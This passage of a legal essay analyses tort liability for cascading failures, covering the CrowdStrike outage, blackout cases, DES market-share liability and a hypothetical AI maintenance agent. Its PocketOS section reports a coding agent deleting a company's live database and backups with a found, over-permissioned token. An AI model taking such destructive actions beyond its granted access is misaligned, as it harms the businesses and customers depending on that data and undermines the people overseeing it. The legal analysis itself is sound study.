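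Almost all the money therefore depends on how careless CrowdStrike was. In Georgia, gross negligence means not taking even the slight care that an inattentive person would take. CrowdStrike can reply that it did check the update, since its automatic validation passed the file "despite containing problematic content data". Delta will say that a check hardly counts as care if it misses an error that crashes every machine it reaches. The security experts Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, whom Musser cites, argued that CrowdStrike could have avoided a major failure by sending the update to 1 percent of users first, then 10 percent, then everyone. That precaution takes a few hours and the possible loss runs to billions, so ordinary negligence looks easy to prove under the Carroll Towing formula, though gross negligence is a closer question.

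Even without a liability cap, Delta might not recover all its losses. American Airlines had resumed most of its operations by that evening, but Delta took longer. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the delay on Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of their help. Delta says the help came too late and that it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. A jury that believed CrowdStrike could make Delta bear part of the loss.

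On the day Delta sued in the Georgia court, CrowdStrike filed its own case in federal court, asking for a declaration that the contract's limits apply and that it was not grossly negligent, according to the law firm FMG Law. CrowdStrike reported in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the accounts it filed in March 2026, that Delta's suit had reached discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. No verdict or settlement seems to have become public by early December 2026.

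According to the same note, CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in outage-related expenses over two financial years, after allowing for insurance. That is about 3 percent of the $5.4 billion estimate, and it includes legal fees and other costs as well as any compensation. CrowdStrike also gave customers what it calls commitment packages. It describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial in amount and expects insurance to cover all of them.

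### The passengers

Passengers were one step further removed from CrowdStrike than airlines such as Delta. Eight travellers on various airlines sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance, hoping to represent everyone whose flight the outage had delayed or cancelled. Most wanted to recover expenses such as new tickets, hotels, meals and Uber rides. One had lost wages and suffered anxiety, chest pains and headaches.

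The US District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025) without reaching foreseeability, proximate cause or economic loss. It relied on the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Negligence is state law, and courts read "related to" broadly enough that the Act also protects an airline's suppliers.

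To show that CrowdStrike should have had them in mind, the passengers alleged that airlines relied heavily on such software and that passengers relied on it to keep planes flying on time. A negligence plaintiff would want to prove these facts, but the judge used them against the passengers, finding that CrowdStrike's work was "core to the provision of airline services" and so within the Act.

He also reasoned that liability would lead cybersecurity companies to change how they served airlines and to charge them more. That is true, and tort law is supposed to have that effect in most industries, but Congress had decided to leave airline services to the market.

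In May, the Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in a single word (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the passengers then asked all the court's judges to reconsider, this time emphasising the stress and physical injuries they had suffered while stranded. The Act leaves room for personal injury claims, but the trial court had limited that exception to injuries from operating or maintaining an aircraft. No ruling on the request seems to have been published.

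Some passengers also sued Delta, and part of that case survived, but the court dismissed the claim of one plaintiff, John Brennan. According to Cyber Daily, Brennan said that he and his wife missed a $10,000 anniversary cruise and were offered only $219.45 in compensation.

The passengers' defeat is little guide to how the hospitals and shops in the invented cascade would fare, since no similar Act protects companies that supply scheduling software to shops. Without the Act, the stranger rule would probably have applied to the passengers, because they had no contract with CrowdStrike and their hotel bills were pure economic loss.

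### What counts as "the product itself"?

The rule in *East River* bars a tort claim when a product damages only itself. If it damages "other property", the buyer can usually sue in tort, so lawyers argue about what counts as part of the product. In *East River* the manufacturer had supplied each turbine as a complete unit, so the Supreme Court treated a turbine wrecked by one bad component as a product that had damaged itself. Eleven years later the Court considered a fishing boat that caught fire and sank. The boat's first owner had added a skiff and a net, and the Court held that these were other property because the shipbuilder had not sold them with the boat.

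Software makes the line harder to draw, since customers often buy it to run something they already own. In *Golden Spread Electric Cooperative v. Emerson* (2020), a Texas power cooperative hired the automation company Emerson to replace a steam turbine's controls, and blamed the new control software when the turbine was damaged. If the product was the control system alone, the turbine was other property, but the Fifth Circuit still applied the economic loss rule and rejected the tort claims. The result makes sense given the parties' bargain. The whole job was to control that turbine, so damage to it was an obvious risk for the contract to address.

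An agent that a company uses to manage its computer systems is much like Emerson's software. If the agent wrecks those systems, the supplier will argue that they were the subject of the contract, but it cannot make that argument about damage to another firm's systems. The economic loss rule may still apply there if nothing the agent destroyed counts as property.

### Is deleted data damaged property?

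Courts have decided this question both ways, mostly in insurance disputes where they had to interpret policy words such as "physical" or "tangible."

In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut wiped the programming from a distributor's mainframe computers but left the hardware working. A federal court in Arizona held that the computers had still suffered physical damage, because a computer that has lost its function is as useless to its owner as a broken one. Twenty years later, a federal court in Maryland reached a similar conclusion about an embroidery business that had lost its artwork files to ransomware and was left with slower computers.

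On the other side, a California appeals court held in *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003) that an insurance agency had suffered no physical loss when a mistake destroyed its client database. The agency had to pay people to re-enter the data, but the court thought that information stored in a computer has no material existence. Ohio's highest court ruled similarly in a 2022 ransomware case. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property, though it accepted that an unusable computer is tangible property.

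That last distinction seems sensible, because a disabled machine is a physical object that has stopped working, while deleting a file may leave every physical object working. But Musser classes both computer shutdowns and deleted data as purely economic injuries, which is how courts have mostly treated them in tort. Courts do let a case proceed when a bug physically injures someone. One of his examples is a heart monitor whose faulty software burned a patient's heart.

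Courts have a practical reason to hesitate before treating a crash as property damage. Restarting a crashed computer may take a technician fifteen minutes, but if the crash counts as property damage, the owner can claim for the income lost while the machine was down as well as for the technician's time. For an airline, the lost income may be thousands of times greater. Minor physical damage already leads to large financial claims when a careless driver cuts a factory's own power cable, but the CrowdStrike update crashed about eight million computers at once.

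### PocketOS: an agent deletes a live database

In April 2026 an AI agent did almost exactly what the maintenance agent does in the example. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

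The agent tried to fix a mismatch between login credentials by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which had broader permissions than PocketOS had realised. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* adds that PocketOS eventually recovered its data, and warns that some of the story relies on the chatbot's own explanation of its actions.

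Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he complained that Railway, the company hosting the data, let one command erase a volume without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. Railway had also been encouraging its customers to use coding agents.

At least four companies could share the fault: Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself, which had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Any claim by PocketOS would probably have to start with its contracts. Musser notes that software suppliers routinely disclaim or limit their liability in standard terms and that courts routinely enforce those terms, even against customers who had no chance to negotiate. Delta had the bargaining power to obtain an exception for gross negligence, but a start-up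 that accepts standard terms gets only what the supplier offers.

The car rental firms are in an even weaker position. Their contracts are with PocketOS, a small business that had just lost its own data. They would be claiming lost income from Anthropic, Cursor or Railway without a contract with any of them. A motorist who arrived to find no record of a booking would be one step further removed from those companies.

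### Should software developers owe a professional's duty?

Musser would change some of this. He first points out an odd result of existing reform proposals, most of which would make developers liable only for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that a hacker can exploit. In 2017 Russian hackers slipped the malware NotPetya into the products of a small Ukrainian accounting-software company, which could hardly have stopped them. Under those proposals that company might have had to pay, while CrowdStrike, which by most accounts had cut corners, would owe nothing because no hacker was involved. Developers would also have a reason to release security fixes without testing them, which could cause another outage like CrowdStrike's.

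Musser would cover every kind of flaw but restrict who can sue. Developers would owe a duty only to people in "near-privity" with them, meaning those who have a contract or a relationship very close to one. He takes the model from professional malpractice, where a client can sue a careless lawyer in tort despite having a contract, but outsiders generally cannot. He thinks this limit is necessary because software failures hit so many people at once that a wider duty could bankrupt a developer over one mistake. Others would rather curtail the economic loss rule for software.

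The comparison with lawyers has a weakness because software developers, unlike lawyers, need no licence and have no professional rules against liability waivers. In most states, those rules stop lawyers from making clients sign away malpractice claims in advance unless the client has independent advice. Courts have rejected claims for "computer malpractice" since the 1970s, partly because they did not recognise software development as a profession. Unless a legislature also restricted liability caps, a developer could accept the duty Musser proposes and then use a contract to limit its liability to two years' fees. His proposal would still help customers in states where the economic loss rule is strict and the contract does not address liability, but it would not help the passengers.

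### Losses A and C

In the invented cascade, the database owner rented space on the AI company's storage system, so loss A falls on a direct customer, as Delta's loss did. The hospitals and shops in loss C are in the same position as Delta's passengers because they had contracts with the database owner but not with the AI company.

Suppose the owner pays the AI company $300,000 a year, and their contract caps liability at twice that amount. The owner can then recover at most $600,000 of its $4 million loss. A court might also allow a tort claim, either by treating the deleted database as property or by finding a duty independent of the contract, but most liability caps cover both tort and contract claims.

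Suppose also that the owner has 1,000 customers, each paying $2,000 a year under a contract with the same kind of cap. Together they lost $30 million, but they can claim at most $4 million, and only from the owner. If their contracts exclude lost income, as Delta's does, they may get little more than a refund. The owner cannot pass on the $4 million because its own claim has already reached the cap, and it may not survive the loss with yearly sales of $2 million.

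| | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI company pays the owner | $0.6 million | up to $8 million |
| Owner pays its customers | up to $4 million | up to $4 million |
| Customers bear | at least $26 million | at least $26 million |

The second column assumes that the contract between the AI company and the owner has an exception like Delta's. The owner could then claim its own $4 million and perhaps the $4 million it owes its customers. It would have to show that letting an agent delete shared data without human review was extremely careless. The PocketOS incident would help, because it was well publicised and any company that runs such an agent after April 2026 has been warned.

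Little changes for the customers, because their own contracts still limit what they can claim from the owner, whose fault may have been no worse than a missing backup. A large hospital group could have negotiated a higher cap or a direct promise from the storage company, but few shops would know whom to ask.

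## Blackouts in New York and Texas: when injured people are owed no duty

The patients in loss B, whose operations the deleted database delayed, start with a stronger claim than the shops and suppliers, because negligence law ordinarily protects people from bodily injury. But judges have sometimes held, most clearly in cases about power cuts, that a company owed no duty even to people it had physically hurt, because one failure had affected so many people at once.

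### A fall on dark stairs

On July 13, 1977, lightning hit the power system of Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, and most of the city lost power for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, aged 77, lived in a Queens apartment building where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day, he was going to the basement to get water when he fell on the dark, defective stairs and was injured. He sued Con Edison and his landlord, Belle Realty.

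A jury had already found Con Edison grossly negligent in a grocery chain's suit over spoiled food and lost business. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld that finding in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981). Among other failings, an employee had not followed instructions to reduce the load on the system after the lightning struck.

In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), the Court of Appeals held by five votes to two that Con Edison owed Strauss no duty on the stairs where he fell. He had a contract with Con Edison for the electricity in his apartment, but his landlord held the contract for the stairs. The ruling left him only his claim against the landlord. If he had tripped in his own kitchen, where he was a customer, he might well have won against Con Edison. The grocery chain, which was a customer, kept its verdict for spoiled food and lost business caused by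 the same gross negligence.

### The fear of crushing liability

Judge Judith Kaye, who wrote for the majority, accepted that the injury might have been foreseeable and that a company can owe a duty to people with whom it has no contract. She rejected the claim on policy grounds, saying that courts have a responsibility "to limit the legal consequences of wrongs to a controllable degree" and to protect defendants from crushing liability.

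A dissenting judge in the court below had pointed out that the tenants of one building are a small and known group. The Court of Appeals had once let a member of a partnership sue the partnership's accountants on similar grounds. Kaye answered that Con Edison's agreement with Belle Realty was no different from its agreements with millions of other customers. If tenants could sue over dark stairs, so could their guests, delivery workers, people in offices and customers in shops. She thought the contract was the only limit on liability that a court could defend.

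Judge Bernard Meyer, dissenting, agreed that policy can limit a duty and that a judge should decide where the limit lies. He objected that the majority had assumed the liability would be crushing. Con Edison could spread the cost by asking its regulator for higher rates or a lower return for shareholders. Otherwise the injured people would bear it, or the state would if they lost their savings and went on welfare. Meyer wanted Con Edison to prove that it faced a catastrophe before the court excused it. He thought it perverse that a grossly negligent company should owe less because it had hurt more people.

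Kaye replied that a court making a rule for future blackouts did not need a hearing to see what a city-wide loss of power would do. That is reasonable up to a point, since evidence from one blackout might not help predict the effects of the next. But a blackout injures far fewer people than the millions it inconveniences, and her opinion does not estimate how many the 1977 blackout injured or what Con Edison might owe them. The claims could have been counted by then, because eight years had passed and the ordinary deadline for injury suits was three.

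Another tenant, Nicholas Longo, had already won a jury trial and a judgment of $78,138 after falling down the stairs of his building on the night of the blackout. An appeals court reversed the judgment because the issue was identical to the one in *Strauss*, according to Cetient's *Longo v. New York City Educational Construction Fund*. New York courts still follow the rule. New York Appellate Digest describes a later case in which Con Edison owed no duty to a man who fell in a common area during a power cut, even though he was a shareholder in the cooperative that owned the building.

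### Where the rule came from, and what it left recoverable

Kaye relied heavily on *Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), an opinion Cardozo wrote in the same year as *Palsgraf*. A water company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer to supply its fire hydrants. PastPaperHero's *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co* recounts that a fire spread to a warehouse and destroyed it, and that the owner alleged the company knew about the fire but failed to provide enough water pressure.

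Cardozo held that the city's contract gave the owner no right to sue. He also rejected the negligence claim, distinguishing a company that sets a harmful force in motion from one that fails to supply a benefit. Otherwise, he feared, anyone who signed such a contract would owe a duty to "an indefinite number of potential beneficiaries".

*Strauss* took this idea much further. The warehouse owner had lost property through ordinary negligence at worst, whereas Strauss had suffered bodily injury through gross negligence. Cardozo had left open what would happen if a company showed "reckless and wanton indifference", but Kaye decided that Con Edison's conduct did not reach that level.

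In *Koch v. Consolidated Edison* (1984), New York City and other public bodies sued Con Edison over the same blackout. According to H2O's *The New York Blackout Case*, they claimed for overtime paid to police, fire, sanitation and hospital staff, for lost revenue such as tolls and fares, and for property damage by looters and vandals. The Court of Appeals rejected the claims for overtime and lost revenue but let the property damage claim continue. It also held that Con Edison could not relitigate the finding of gross negligence, as LexPlug's *Koch v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York, Inc* explains.

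Private customers had narrower rights. A food store sued over looting that it blamed on the dark streets outside, and lost because its own contract did not cover street lighting. LexPlug's *Lilpan Food Corp. v. Consolidated Edison Co* notes that a utility may still be liable for direct losses such as spoiled food. Even for those losses, the customer has to prove gross negligence, because Con Edison's tariff, its state-approved schedule of terms and prices, excludes liability for ordinary negligence.

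### The Texas storm of 2021

In February 2021 an Arctic storm known as Uri sent temperatures in Texas into single digits Fahrenheit. Demand for electricity reached a winter record while supply fell. Each problem made the other worse because the state's gas and electricity systems depend on each other, as *How Texas' power grid failed in 2021* (Cai, Douglas and Ferman, 2022) explains. Gas producers that lost power could not supply the power stations that ran on gas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages most of the grid, ordered local utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. The emergency lasted four days.

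About 246 people died. One was Lauralene Butler Jackson, aged 84, who was alone in her home in Arlington when the power went out. Curriden (2026) reports in *Texas Courts Cold as Ice to Winter Storm Uri Victims* that her family and about 31,600 other people and businesses sued more than 220 energy companies. Another 1,304 insurers sued to recover what they had paid to policyholders. Five years after the storm, no case had reached trial and no witness had given a deposition.

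The courts removed most of the defendants one group at a time. The trial judge, Sylvia Matthews, dismissed the gas companies because their conduct was too remote from the customers. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held 5–4 that ERCOT had the immunity of a government body. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Grid Operator Immune From Entrust Gross Negligence Suit* (2026) reports that a bankruptcy judge has since applied that immunity even to a claim of gross negligence.

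The power generators had a different defence, that they owed retail customers no duty. Customers accused them of failing to prepare their plants for cold weather, and several investigations had found that some of them had failed to do so despite warnings, according to Texas Scorecard. But in December 2023 the First Court of Appeals in Houston accepted this defence. Texas had split its electricity companies into generators, transmission and distribution utilities, and retailers about two decades earlier. Law360 (2023) reports the court's reasoning that generators were no longer public utilities and that the law prohibited them from having relationships with retail customers. The judges thought that any new duty should come from the legislature.

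The customers may have made their claim easier to reject by describing the duty so broadly. According to the Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), a business group, they claimed generators had to "continuously supply electricity" to the grid, and so to everyone on it. A duty to take reasonable care in preparing a power station for winter would have sounded much more ordinary.

The full First Court refused to reconsider in November 2024. Justice Peter Kelly dissented in *In re Luminant Generation Company LLC* (2024), objecting that the panel had ended the case before anyone could gather evidence. Texas authorities had neither recognised the duty nor ruled it out, and he thought judges should let the common law adapt to the relationships that deregulation had created. On March 27, 2026, the Texas Supreme Court left the dismissal in place without explanation, according to *SCOTX Ends Winter Storm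 Uri Litigation Against Power Generators* (Curriden, 2026).

The Texas Civil Justice League also warned of crushing liability, telling the Supreme Court in Texas that a $10 billion verdict would move wealth from 23 million Texans, or about $435 each if divided evenly, to the thousands of plaintiffs and their lawyers. The League was objecting to the same spreading of losses over customers that Meyer had considered a reason for liability. Meyer's view seems better when a few hundred families would otherwise bear the deaths alone, but it is less persuasive for businesses that could have insured themselves.

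### The claims that survive

As of early December 2026, the main surviving claims are for gross negligence against the transmission and distribution utilities, which deliver the power. The Texas Lawbook reports that the Fourteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the ordinary negligence claims against them but found that their tariff allowed claims for gross negligence and intentional nuisance.

In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed the nuisance claims as well, because the utilities had not created the cold. Its opinion, *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC* (on FindLaw), gave the customers another chance to plead gross negligence. Under Texas law they must show that the utilities knew of an extreme risk and did not care. They must also allege that the utilities could have reduced the deaths and injuries while obeying ERCOT's rules. For example, the customers say the utilities promised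 to rotate the power cuts but left some homes without heat for days. The court expressly did not decide whether the utilities owed a duty.

CenterPoint Energy, one of those utilities, said in its annual report for 2025 that most plaintiffs had filed new versions of their claims. Its lawyers have argued that the claims must fail because the plaintiffs did not file a proper certificate from an engineer, and an appeal on that point was pending. There seems to have been no ruling on the new versions since. Davidson (2026), in *Court tosses investment firm's Winter Storm Uri claims*, reports that the First Court dismissed a separate group of claims that an investment firm had acquired.

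Litigation over Hurricane Beryl, which cut power in the Houston area in 2024, may help injured people. A Texas judge dismissed one business's claim for outage losses but, in January 2026, let several claims for personal injury or property damage proceed. The utility, CenterPoint, has appealed. Two of its insurers have refused to cover claims over the outages, citing an exclusion for failure to supply. Their refusal weakens the argument that companies can spread such losses through insurance, at least under the policies they now hold.

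### Is an AI provider like a power company?

An AI company's lawyers could rely heavily on these cases. Thousands of organisations may depend on one provider, and the people who depend on those organisations may never have heard of it. Strauss was one contract away from Con Edison, through his landlord. The patients are further from the company that ran the maintenance agent, because they deal with a hospital, which deals with the database owner, which rents space from the company. Their position looks more like that of retail customers in Texas, who were several businesses away from the generators.

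The comparison is weaker on why those businesses are separate. Texas law kept generators and retail customers apart, but no comparable law stops an AI company from dealing with hospitals or finding out whether its customers do. If a long chain of contracts were enough to defeat a duty, a company could protect itself just by selling through intermediaries.

A power company must also serve everyone who applies. It cannot turn away a building with bad stairs or easily charge the owner more for the risk. Kaye relied on Con Edison's obligation to serve the public when she refused to treat Belle Realty's tenants as a special group. An AI company, by contrast, can refuse hospital work, charge more for it, or require human approval before an agent deletes anything. A storage company that negotiates a contract with a hospital scheduling firm is closer to the accountants, who knew which partners would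 rely on their work.

The difference in regulation between utilities and AI companies is only limited help to the patients. A regulator sets a utility's prices and approves its tariff, including its limits on liability, so the public gets something in return for giving up claims. Nobody reviews an AI company's standard terms in that way. But the tariff did not defeat Strauss's claim, because it excluded liability only for ordinary negligence. Meyer even treated regulation as a reason to hold Con Edison liable, since the regulator could let it charge more to compensate its victims. An AI company can raise prices without permission, although its competitors may make that difficult.

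The patients' best argument is probably the distinction in *Moch* between setting a harmful force in motion and failing to supply water. The maintenance agent destroyed other people's data, which looks much more like setting a harmful force in motion, though the company would prefer to call it an interruption of service. The patients' lawyers should therefore claim a duty to take care not to delete other people's data, rather than a duty to keep everything running, which is what the Texas customers claimed. This distinction might not be enough in New York, because Kaye's reasoning depended mainly on the number of possible victims.

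### When a court might deny loss B

In most states, a judge would probably find that the patients were owed a duty, because courts set aside the ordinary duty to avoid physical harm on policy grounds only in exceptional classes of case. The patients' $6 million in claims would be unlikely to ruin a large AI company. Allowing them would not require a court to compensate every supplier and shop worker, since the stranger rule would still bar most of those claims.

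The risk that a court will find no duty grows with the size of the failure. Suppose one provider's agents managed data for most hospitals in the country, and the same mistake injured a thousand times as many patients. Their claims would come to $6 billion, and a judge who followed *Strauss* might decide that only the company's own customers could sue. Proof of gross negligence might not help, because Strauss had that proof and still lost. The patients would do better before a judge who took Meyer's approach and required the company to prove from its accounts and insurance policies that it could not pay.

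Even a company that could not pay every claim could be held liable for part of the harm. In the Buffalo case, a maritime statute limited Kinsman's liability largely to the value of its ship, which left something for the victims to share. If a court finds no duty, the victims get nothing from that defendant. The patients could still sue a hospital that had carelessly kept no paper schedule, as Strauss could sue his landlord. The hospital would then have to try to recover the money from the database owner under a contract that caps its claim at $4,000.

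## The DES cases: harm proved, but not who caused it

Julius Strauss knew which company's power had failed, but he lost because the court found that it owed him no duty. Hundreds of women who sued over the pregnancy drug DES had strong evidence that the drug had made them ill, but they could not say which company had made the pills their mothers took. People harmed by an AI agent could be in a similar position if nobody keeps a record of what it did.

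DES is a synthetic version of the hormone oestrogen. British researchers invented it in 1937 and never patented it, so any company could make it. From 1947, American companies sold it to prevent miscarriage, all using the same formula. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration banned that use because studies had linked the drug to a vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took it. The cancer took at least ten years to appear. As many as 300 companies had sold DES by the time of the ban, and pharmacists had usually filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock.

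The Illinois Supreme Court's *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1990) describes a typical search for the maker. Sandra Smith, born in Chicago in 1953, developed the cancer in her twenties. Her mother's clinic dispensed drugs by number, so the prescription said only "Tab 98". The doctor and the person who bought drugs for the clinic had died before she sued. Eighty-one companies had sold tablets of that strength.

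### Two hunters

Courts already had a rule for a simpler version of this problem, from the California Supreme Court's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when a bird flew up between them. The other two could see Summers 75 yards away, and both fired at the bird in his direction. A pellet hit him in the eye. Both men were using the same size of shot, and the court could not tell whose gun the pellet came from.

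Under the ordinary rule, Summers would have lost against both men, because each was only fifty percent likely to have fired the pellet, just short of "more likely than not". The court thought it unfair to let both careless men escape liability just because only one had caused the injury. It shifted the burden of proof, so that each hunter had to show that he had not fired the pellet. Neither could, so each was liable for all the damages.

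Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from any one defendant, who may then ask the others to contribute. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim loses whatever a bankrupt or missing defendant would have paid.

### Paying by market share

Judith Sindell, who had developed a malignant bladder tumour, sued eleven of the roughly 200 companies that might have made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court decided that the hunters' rule did not fit. Both hunters had been in court, whereas the company that made Sindell's mother's pills might not be among those she had sued. The companies had copied each other's testing and marketing, but this is common in any industry and did not mean they had acted together.

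The court made a new rule by four votes to three. A plaintiff must sue companies that together sold a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company must then prove that it could not have made the pills, or pay a share of the damages equal to its market share. One company had already been dismissed from the case by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born.

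The court expected each company's payments over many cases to come close to the harm its own pills had done. Suppose a company had 10 percent of the market, and ten women each suffered injuries worth $1 million. The company probably made the pills in one of the ten cases. It pays $100,000 in each case, or $1 million in total, the cost of one injury. Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even when it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. In this example, the company probably pays in nine cases where it didn't make the pills. His objection is strong if the purpose of tort law is to match one wrongdoer with one victim, but weaker if the purpose is to make companies pay for the harm they do.

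*Sindell* did not settle who bears the share of makers that are missing from the case. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that the plaintiff does, because each maker is liable only for its own market share. If a woman with $1 million in damages sues makers with 50, 30 and 10 percent of the market, and the companies that held the other 10 percent have closed, she can recover at most $900,000.

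| Maker's market share | Shares paid separately | Shares scaled up to 100 percent | Most it could have to pay under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $500,000 | $555,556 | $1,000,000 |
| 30 percent | $300,000 | $333,333 | $1,000,000 |
| 10 percent | $100,000 | $111,111 | $1,000,000 |
| **Left unpaid** | **$100,000** | **$0** | **$0** |

The court made each company pay only its own share, so the woman bears the last $100,000 herself. Joint liability could have made the smallest company pay for every company's pills. The judges called scaling up the shares "ingenious" but rejected it too, since each company would still pay for some pills it had not made.

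Washington's highest court instead started by presuming that the companies in the case had equal shares and made up the whole market. The smallest maker in the table would start with a third of the damages, $333,333, and could reduce that to $100,000 only by proving its actual market share.

### New York removes the escape

Nearly 500 DES cases were pending in New York when the state's highest court decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). The court made each company pay only its own share of the damages, based on its share of the market. It used the national market because California's courts had failed to measure shares of any smaller one. Unlike California's courts, it made a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy pay even if the company could prove that the plaintiff's mother had taken another company's pill.

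The New York Court of Appeals reasoned that a company should not escape liability just because its pill had a memorable shape. It based liability on the risk each company had created for the public, which almost abandons the but-for test. Judge Milton Mollen would have excused companies that proved they had not caused the harm and held the rest jointly liable, so that the women recovered in full. The Dutch Supreme Court took much the same view in 1992. It let DES daughters claim their full loss from any company that had sold the drug at the relevant time, unless the company proved it had not caused the harm.

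Four years before *Hymowitz*, the same New York court had rejected Strauss's claim because it feared how many others might follow. The legislature had since revived DES claims that were too old to bring, so the judges could hardly refuse because of the number of claimants. They called DES "a singular case" and did not encourage anyone to extend the rule.

### The states that refused

Sandra Smith lost in the Illinois Supreme Court, which noted that four states had adopted some form of market share liability and that no two agreed on how it should work. The court's most practical objection was the lack of sales figures. A Los Angeles judge had spent more than four weeks trying to work out the DES market before concluding that the data did not exist. In Smith's own case, 63 of the 81 possible makers were missing. The court also thought the rule unfair to women who could identify the maker,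 since they would get nothing if that company was bankrupt, while a woman who could not identify it could claim from a whole industry.

Iowa and Missouri refused as well. Missouri's judges argued that the rule does little for safety if every company pays regardless of how careful it has been. This argument is fairly weak for DES. The formula was fixed, so a company could be careful mainly by testing the drug, warning about it or not selling it, and a company that did not sell it paid nothing. The argument is much stronger for AI agents, because one developer's agent can be far safer than another's.

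Plaintiffs have mostly failed to extend the rule to other products, including vaccines. Wisconsin is an exception, having applied its version to lead paint in 2005. That version lets a jury weigh how much each company added to the risk.

### Asbestos: when every exposure adds to the harm

Ohio's highest court refused to assign liability by market share in asbestos cases because products contained different amounts of asbestos, so a company's sales were a poor measure of the danger it had created. But people with asbestos-related cancer can often prove causation more easily, because each exposure adds to the risk and several companies may have contributed to the same illness.

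Charles Rutherford worked at a California naval shipyard for 40 years, often in clouds of asbestos dust from many manufacturers' products, and died of lung cancer in 1988. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that his family did not have to show whose fibres had started the cancer. They had to show only that, in reasonable medical probability, a company's product had been a substantial factor in his risk of getting it. Because the family could prove this, the court saw no need to shift the burden of proof to the defendants, as it had with the hunters.

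The jury put 1.2 percent of the fault on Owens-Illinois, whose insulation the shipyard had used. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as lost earnings and medical bills, but each is liable only for its own share of losses such as grief. After deductions for other companies' settlements, Owens-Illinois owed $177,047 of the family's $278,510 in economic damages. It owed only $2,160 of the $280,000 in other damages.

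Britain has also debated whether each defendant should pay only a share of the damages or be liable for all of them. In 2006 the House of Lords held that when a worker developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, each employer that had exposed him to asbestos should pay only a share. Within months Parliament restored joint liability for that disease because so many of the employers had closed.

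The asbestos rule has limits. *Evidence Based Science In The Courtroom* (2021), a commentary in Mealey's Litigation Report: Asbestos, argues that a trivial dose is not enough to prove causation under *Rutherford*. A note by the law firm Gordon Rees, *lenient asbestos causation standard rejected in toxic tort case*, describes a lawsuit over a chemical in which the defendants kept the rule from applying because scientists disagreed about whether the chemical caused the cancer at all.

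### Several agents on one system

Which agent caused a harm matters only if the agents belong to different companies. Hugging Face would not need to prove which of OpenAI's 700 attacking agents opened a particular file, because OpenAI ran them all.

Suppose instead that agents from four companies could delete volumes on the storage system in the invented cascade, and that no log records which agent deleted the scheduling database. If all four companies had carelessly let their agents delete shared data without human review, a judge could treat them like the hunters. The patients could then claim their full $6 million from any of the four that was still solvent. If each company owed only an equal share, one bankruptcy would cost the patients $1.5 million.

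The patients' position would be much worse if two of the companies had been careful. The hunters' rule requires proof that one of the careless parties did the damage, and here a careful company's agent might have done it. The patients would be back to a fifty percent chance, which is not enough.

Often, though, the agents' mistakes will combine to cause the harm. One agent might wrongly label the volume as idle, a second delete its backup, and a third delete the volume itself. Each mistake is then a but-for cause, and a jury can divide the fault in the usual way. Or four companies' agents might flood a server with requests until it fails, which resembles asbestos exposure more than a stray pellet. Yao points out that tort law has long had joint and several liability, comparative fault and contribution between wrongdoers, and that people debating AI neglect these doctrines by blaming either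 the user or the developer for everything. *Operational Agency* (2026) also favours comparative fault, but acknowledges the argument that mixed human and machine contributions are harder to divide.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more pessimistic, claiming that when a failure spreads from one compromised agent through a network of well-behaved ones, there is no proximate cause of the kind tort law requires. That goes too far, since the Buffalo judges cleared the owner of the ship that hit the bridge but still found that those who had let the first ship loose were liable for the flood.

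The paper is more convincing about evidence. Each company sees only part of what happened, and in the worst case nobody can trace an attack. Some harms may also show up only in statistics, as when agents make a bad outcome slightly more common across a population. The DES rules would not help those victims, because a DES daughter still had to prove that DES had caused her illness.

### Are agents interchangeable?

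In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that market share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models resemble one another, and some of the harm may appear only years later. She also expects the rule to encourage companies to keep track of the AI products they release.

She is right about the size of the industry. A plaintiff could probably sue developers that together hold nearly all of the market, so the unpaid share of damages would be small. Some of her examples, such as gene editing done with AI, do involve a delay, but a cascade like the hypothetical one does not, since hospitals there were postponing operations by morning.

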